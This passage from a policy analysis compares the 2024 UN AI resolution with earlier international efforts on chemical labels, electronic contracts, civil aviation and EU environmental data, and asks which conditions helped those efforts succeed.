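Shared wording wouldn't prove that the resolution shaped a national rule. The Assembly took the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" from Biden's October 2023 executive order, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution*. The G7's code of conduct, published on the same day as the order, also uses it. A government that now promises "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI could have taken the phrase from any of the three. Better evidence would be a minister crediting the resolution with a particular provision, as Iida credited the OECD's principles, or a drafting record that shows such a link.

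President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as *Comparing Apples to Oranges* reports. Three days later, he ordered agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government and report how much computing power they used. The resolution encourages countries to test AI systems for risks before they go into use. When the American government dropped these reporting requirements, it moved away from a practice it had just persuaded the rest of the Assembly to recommend.

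The American reversal shows that a change of government can matter much more than a text that every country accepted. The United States remained committed to the OECD's principles under both presidents, and those principles didn't prevent the change in its policy either. But the resolution may still have had an effect elsewhere. Executive orders are unusually easy to revoke, and a country with a law on safety testing might have kept it. The resolution may also have helped officials in smaller countries persuade their ministers to act, which would be hard to see from outside.

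### Do regulators accept each other's work?

The OECD's principles, UNESCO's recommendation and the Council of Europe's convention do not oblige regulators to accept tests or audits from abroad. They could affect practice only indirectly, for instance if shared definitions made it easier to design a common form.

National rules often don't give regulators any risk assessments that a foreign regulator could accept. Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing severe risks require anyone to send the result to a named authority. Two countries might therefore use the same definition of AI and require the same kind of assessment, but their regulators would still have no evidence to exchange.

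The G7's Hiroshima process has at least led companies to answer the same questions in public, but its reports don't replace any national requirement. The joint tests by government institutes come closest to compatible practice. They grew out of a statement that ten countries and the EU signed in Seoul in May 2024, so in this case an international text did lead to shared work. The signers had agreed on a practical task for institutes they already had or planned to set up, and none had to change a law to take part.

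## What do older international agreements show?

Some effects of the AI texts may not have appeared yet, but governments have been trying for much longer to agree on compatible rules for chemicals, electronic contracts, aircraft and maps. These four efforts differ in legal force, so they are useful for judging what a non-binding UN text can achieve.

| Field | Text | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical labels | The UN's Globally Harmonized System (GHS), 2003 | None, and states can adopt it in parts |
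| Electronic contracts | UNCITRAL's Model Law on Electronic Commerce, 1996 | None, and states can copy and alter it |
| Civil aviation | The Chicago Convention, 1944 | A treaty, but states can depart from its technical standards if they report it |
| Environmental maps | The EU's INSPIRE directive, 2007 | Binding on EU members |

### Chemical labels

In the 1990s, the same chemical could need a different warning in each country where a company sold it. For example, if a dose of 257 milligrams per kilogram of body weight killed half the rats in a laboratory test, American rules classed the substance as toxic, EU rules classed it as harmful, and Chinese rules didn't class it as dangerous. Exporters had to relabel their products, and foreign labels could mislead workers.

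Governments called for a common system for classifying and labelling chemicals in 1992. Ten years later, a UN committee of experts finished the Globally Harmonized System (GHS) by combining four existing systems. The GHS uses numerical thresholds to sort substances into hazard categories. The substance in the example falls into the third category for acute poisons, so under the GHS its label must have a skull and crossbones and the word "Danger". But the GHS is not legally binding, and a government can adopt it for factories but not for household products, or leave out the mildest categories.

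In 2002, UN members set a goal of having the system fully working by 2008. Persson, Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and colleagues (2017), in *The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals*, checked national laws nine years after that deadline. They found 50 countries had passed laws covering workplaces, farming and consumer products, 15 had covered only some of these or were still finishing their laws, and 128 had passed none. The 28 countries then in the EU make up over half of the 50, because a single EU regulation covers them all. UNITAR (2021) cites a 2019 UN assessment, which found that most countries had still not implemented the system.

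Richer countries with more effective governments were more likely to have a GHS law. Among World Trade Organization members, 38% had one, compared with 15% of non-members. These are only correlations, and a capable government may be better at both joining the WTO and writing chemicals law. Ratifying the main chemicals treaties and joining the UN's voluntary chemicals programme predicted little, because nearly every country had done so. Universal support for the 2024 AI resolution may likewise be a poor guide to which countries will act on it.

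Countries that adopted the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) now use the same symbols and mostly the same thresholds. Their laws still differ most in what they cover. By 2017, thirteen countries, including the United States, Japan and Brazil, had applied the system only to workplaces.

Countries also follow different versions of the GHS. The UN's experts revise it about every two years, but Persson and colleagues report that some countries wrote one version into law without any way to update it. *Globally Harmonised System GHS by Country*, from the consultancy H2 Compliance, lists South Korea as following the fourth revision and New Zealand and Brazil the seventh. Improving a common standard can therefore create new differences between countries. UNITAR advises governments to include an updating mechanism in their laws.

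There is much less evidence on whether the GHS made anyone safer. Persson and colleagues counted laws but did not count poisonings, and they left enforcement for later research. In 2012 the American workplace safety agency forecast that its version of the GHS would prevent 43 deaths a year, but it was assessing its own rule.

### Electronic contracts

Many countries' laws used to require paper documents and handwritten signatures for trade. In 1985 UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, and the General Assembly asked governments to review these requirements. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, says states were slow to respond and UNCITRAL eventually concluded that uniform rules were necessary. UNCITRAL began work on them in 1992 and adopted them as a model law in June 1996.

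The model law has fewer than 20 articles, and most of them apply one idea, called functional equivalence. UNCITRAL asked what paper was for and accepted anything electronic that served the same purpose. If a law requires a contract to be in writing, an electronic message is enough if people can read it again later. If a law requires a signature, any method is enough if it identifies the signer, shows their approval and is reliable enough for the purpose. The articles don't depend on a particular technology, so they didn't go out of date when people stopped using fax machines.

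In December 1996, the General Assembly recommended that all states "give favourable consideration" to the model law when writing or revising their own laws. Unlike the 2024 AI resolution, the 1996 resolution came with a text that a parliament could copy into a bill. UNCITRAL also wrote a guide for legislators and collects court cases that apply the model law.

More than 80 countries have since passed laws based on or influenced by the model law. UNCITRAL uses "influenced" in its notes for the uniform acts that American states and Canadian provinces drew on. In another note, it makes an exception for the provisions on certification and electronic signatures, where national laws still differ most. Some countries accept almost any method of signing, while others give full legal weight only to signatures with an approved certificate. A company can therefore make an electronic contract in most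 of these countries but may not be able to sign it the same way in all of them.

UNCTAD calls the model law "a great success" as a basis for national reform. The number of countries that used it supports this, though UNCTAD is not an independent judge, since it and the body that wrote the model law are both part of the UN. The model law's effect on trade is harder to establish. Countries would have had to recognise electronic contracts anyway once businesses went online, so the model law probably made their laws more similar, and perhaps led them to pass those laws earlier, but it did not cause all the trade that followed.

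### Aircraft

An airliner can cross six countries in a day, and it can't carry a different crew and radio for each. In 1944, governments meeting in Chicago agreed on a treaty to deal with this, and 193 states now belong to it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that the treaty created, keeps national rules compatible in four steps:

1. ICAO's council adopts a technical standard by a two-thirds vote.
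2. Under Article 38, a state that doesn't follow the standard must tell ICAO how its own practice differs.
3. Under Article 33, states must accept each other's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences, provided that the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum.
4. ICAO audits how well each state supervises its airlines, and has done so routinely since 1999.

Article 38 lets states keep some differences without making flying more dangerous. American controllers, for example, give air pressure in inches of mercury, while most of the world uses hectopascals. A pilot who mixed them up could misjudge the plane's altitude. Because the difference is on record, airlines can train their crews for it. But the record is incomplete because some states are slow to report.

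Aviation rules for licences, runways, radio calls and accident investigations are now similar almost everywhere, but enforcement varies. On average, states satisfy only about 70% of the audit questions set by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The United States has also rated foreign aviation regulators since 1992, and airlines from a country with a failing grade can't add American routes. That gives governments a commercial reason to improve, which ICAO couldn't provide by itself.

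Flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings in 2018–2022, compared with one for every 350,000 in 1968–1977. But better engines, navigation and training also contributed to this 39-fold improvement, and the study doesn't separate out the effect of common rules. The risk was still more than 30 times higher in the least safe group of countries than in the safest, even though nearly all of these countries had signed the same treaty.

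### Environmental maps

Floods and air pollution cross borders, but until recently the maps governments used to track them often stopped at the border. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Directive 2007/2/EC* (2022), public bodies in the EU shared hardly any such data electronically in 2007. They also used different formats and terms, so combining two countries' maps of one river could take a lot of manual work.

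INSPIRE required governments to list the relevant data they held, describe it in a standard way, put it online and convert it to common formats. It covered 34 themes, from rivers to transport networks, with deadlines up to 2021. Governments didn't have to collect new data or improve what they had.

INSPIRE was binding, but only one government met the deadline for writing it into national law, according to GIM International's *The First Seven Years of INSPIRE Implementation*. The Commission had to threaten the others with legal action, and all of them eventually passed the necessary laws.

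The number of data sets then grew from a baseline of 1,384 in 2007, according to an earlier Commission report on EU Monitor. By 2020, EU members and four neighbouring countries had documented 83,805, according to the full text of the 2022 evaluation, also on EU Monitor. But on average only half of each country's data sets met the rules on interoperability, and at least 12 of the 31 countries were lagging behind. Faveri and colleagues report that more than 95% of the required data sets were accessible through the EU's portal by 2023. Both figures can be right, because a data set can be accessible online without being compatible with those of other countries.

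The scores also depended on who did the checking. Until 2019, governments assessed their own compliance. When the Commission switched to automated checks, both the scores and the number of data sets fell. Some governments were removing duplicates, but the evaluation suggests that some may also have deleted data sets that failed the tests, to improve their results.

The evidence on costs and benefits is mixed. Faveri and colleagues say that Denmark cut its environmental reporting costs by 40%, while Spain spent €48 million converting land records into a form that worked poorly with modern cloud systems. Greece and Italy had to maintain separate systems for domestic and EU purposes. The European Commission found that the benefits matched expectations in countries with detailed studies, but that interoperability was the largest cost and the technical rules were too detailed. Because the Commission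 was evaluating its own law, its criticisms are more persuasive than its praise.

wetransform's *European Spatial Data Infrastructures* offers an explanation for the disappointing results. It argues that the EU should have run more than 90 existing environmental reporting requirements through INSPIRE from the start, so that agencies would have saved work by converting their data. wetransform sells software for this kind of conversion, so it benefits from strict interoperability rules. But the evaluation supports its point about incentives, since it found that people made little use of the data in countries where the only reason to comply was the law.

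In December 2025, the Commission proposed deleting the detailed interoperability rules because of administrative burden and overly prescriptive requirements, according to the European Parliament's summary. EPRS's *Omnibus VIII* (2026) reports that member governments and the Parliament's environment committee wanted to keep a minimum level of interoperability. Negotiators reached a provisional deal in early December 2026 to replace the detailed rules with simpler minimum requirements and a set of best practices, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes deal to streamline environmental data rules across borders* (2026). Even the EU, which can take its members to court, has ended up closer to Costa Rica's "minimal viable interoperability" than to full harmonisation.

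### Do the lessons from INSPIRE hold elsewhere?

Faveri and colleagues studied INSPIRE alongside nanotechnology, telecommunications and the internet to draw lessons for AI. They concluded that governments should make rules adaptable, agree on definitions and measurements early, build trust through verification, and get engineers and regulators to work together.

The paper's best evidence that agreements should be adaptable is INSPIRE, the EU's directive on sharing spatial data. Its 2007 specifications suited maps that rarely changed, so the Netherlands had to build expensive connections to include live air quality readings. But revising an agreement can also cause problems. Each revision of the GHS, the UN's system for classifying and labelling chemicals, can leave some countries on an old version. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, partly avoided both problems by specifying what an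 electronic signature must achieve and leaving the method open. Leaving the method open is harder for AI safety tests, because two laboratories can't compare results unless they use similar methods.

The advice to agree early is only partly right. The GHS came after four big systems already existed, and it still spread, though slowly. Faveri and colleagues count the 1865 telegraph convention as an early success, but they also report that countries had already built incompatible systems and that clerks were copying messages by hand at borders. Late agreement seems possible when the gain is large enough. Specifications agreed too early can become outdated, as INSPIRE's did.

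Their nanotechnology case is more useful for AI. In 2011 the European Commission defined a nanomaterial as a material in which at least half the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. Laboratories measured particles in different ways, so they classified identical materials differently. A research project later produced 23 standard procedures to fix this. The OECD's definition of an AI system could cause the same problem.

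Verification mattered a lot for INSPIRE and aviation but hardly at all for electronic contracts. A country has to trust foreign inspectors to let in foreign aircraft, but not to recognise electronic contracts. AI test results are more like aircraft certificates in this respect. The lesson about engineers and regulators is too general to test, because all four efforts had expert groups and INSPIRE's rules were still too detailed.

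### Which conditions went with success?

Five conditions seem to matter in these cases. The last column of the table shows how the 2024 AI resolution compares on each. The judgments are an interpretation.

| Condition | Chemicals | Electronic contracts | Aviation | INSPIRE | AI resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too detailed | No |
| Technical body that updates it | Yes | Partly, through new texts | Yes | Yes, but slow | No |
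| Commercial gain from compliance | For exporters | Yes | Yes, access to routes | Weak | Indirect at best |
| Help for weaker states | Some | Guide and advice | Yes | EU funding | Requested, but without money |
| Record of departures | Voluntary and patchy | Notes on national laws | Required | Yes, with automated checks | No |

Commercial gain looks like the most important condition. INSPIRE had money, experts, legal force and monitoring, but many of the agencies that did the work gained little from it. The model law had no enforcement but spread widely, because businesses wanted electronic contracts to be legally valid and governments had little reason to insist on paper.

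Four cases can't settle this, particularly since they weren't chosen at random. The amount of work involved could explain the results just as well. A parliament can pass a short law on electronic contracts in a few months, while INSPIRE required public agencies to convert tens of thousands of data sets. If workload explains the difference, the model law succeeded partly because it required less, which is another example of the trade-off between breadth and depth.

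Of the five conditions, the AI resolution comes closest to meeting the one on help for weaker states, though it provided no funds. It contains no threshold or test that a regulator could copy, and it set up no register of national differences. Other bodies could supply some of what is missing. ISO's committees write precise texts, and the network of government testing institutes is developing methods, but the resolution gave neither a mandate.

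The Assembly's 1996 recommendation on electronic commerce was no more binding than the resolution, and dozens of countries acted on it, so the resolution's lack of legal force is not the main problem. An AI resolution would be closer to the 1996 recommendation if it came with a finished incident report form that parliaments could adopt with small changes. Companies would gain from filling in one form instead of many, but the form would depend on national reporting laws, just as the GHS depends on laws that require labels.

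### Is AI enough like aviation?

According to the United Nations transcript, Leonardo Cervera Navas, a senior official at the EU's data protection authority, argued in Geneva that flying works "extremely well" because "the same safety rules apply" whether you board a plane in Kabul or New York. He wanted countries to agree on some basic safety and ethical rules for AI and apply them the same way worldwide.

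Kabul was a poor example. Since 2010, the EU has banned every airline certified in Afghanistan because it doesn't trust the country's safety oversight. ICAO's standards apply in both cities on paper, but passengers' safety also depends on how well each government enforces them and on whether other governments are willing to turn unsafe airlines away. The ban supports a more limited version of his argument, that common rules give regulators a shared basis for deciding which countries' oversight not to trust.

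Regulators would find it harder to apply this model to AI, partly because AI failures are harder to see. A plane crash is usually news within hours, and investigators can search the wreckage. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 2% of 100,000 applicants, it harms 2,000 people, but each sees only one rejection. Even with the Medicare breach, the Australian government noticed nothing for almost three months. Without reliable incident data, AI regulators can't easily learn which rules work in the way aviation regulators have learned from each crash.

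AI also changes much faster than aircraft do. Boeing still makes versions of the 737, which first flew in 1967, and ICAO typically takes about two years to turn a proposal into a standard. If the length of the coding tasks that AI agents can reliably complete keeps tripling every year, roughly the pace that Bengio and colleagues found, it will grow ninefold in those two years. In Geneva, Gill similarly called AI "a different beast", though he said the older multilateral model works very well in some fields.

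Governments also agree less about AI than about aviation safety. They all want to prevent plane crashes, but China and the United States disagree about which political statements a chatbot should refuse to make. The comparison with aviation is therefore much better for accidents and loss of control than for content, privacy or fairness. It also works better for AI that a company sells openly than for models that anyone can download, because people can download them without the kind of permission an aircraft needs to land.

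Aviation's history is also a reason to expect international oversight of AI to develop slowly. ICAO began routine audits 55 years after governments signed the Chicago Convention, whereas Guterres has asked for a framework and independent oversight of AI within one year.

Even in aviation, relying on another country's certificate can be dangerous. American regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding a flight control system that could push the plane's nose down. Other countries largely relied on that approval, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. After the second crash, China and the EU grounded the plane before the United States did, and European regulators later did their own review before letting it fly again. An AI agreement would need to give countries a similar right to suspend a foreign certificate quickly.

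The most useful idea to borrow from aviation may be Article 38's duty to report differences. A government that rejects a common limit on AI could still publish how its tests, definitions and reporting deadlines differ from a shared standard. Companies would know what extra work to expect, and foreign regulators would know which results to question. But this requires a shared standard, and governments haven't yet agreed on one for most AI risks.
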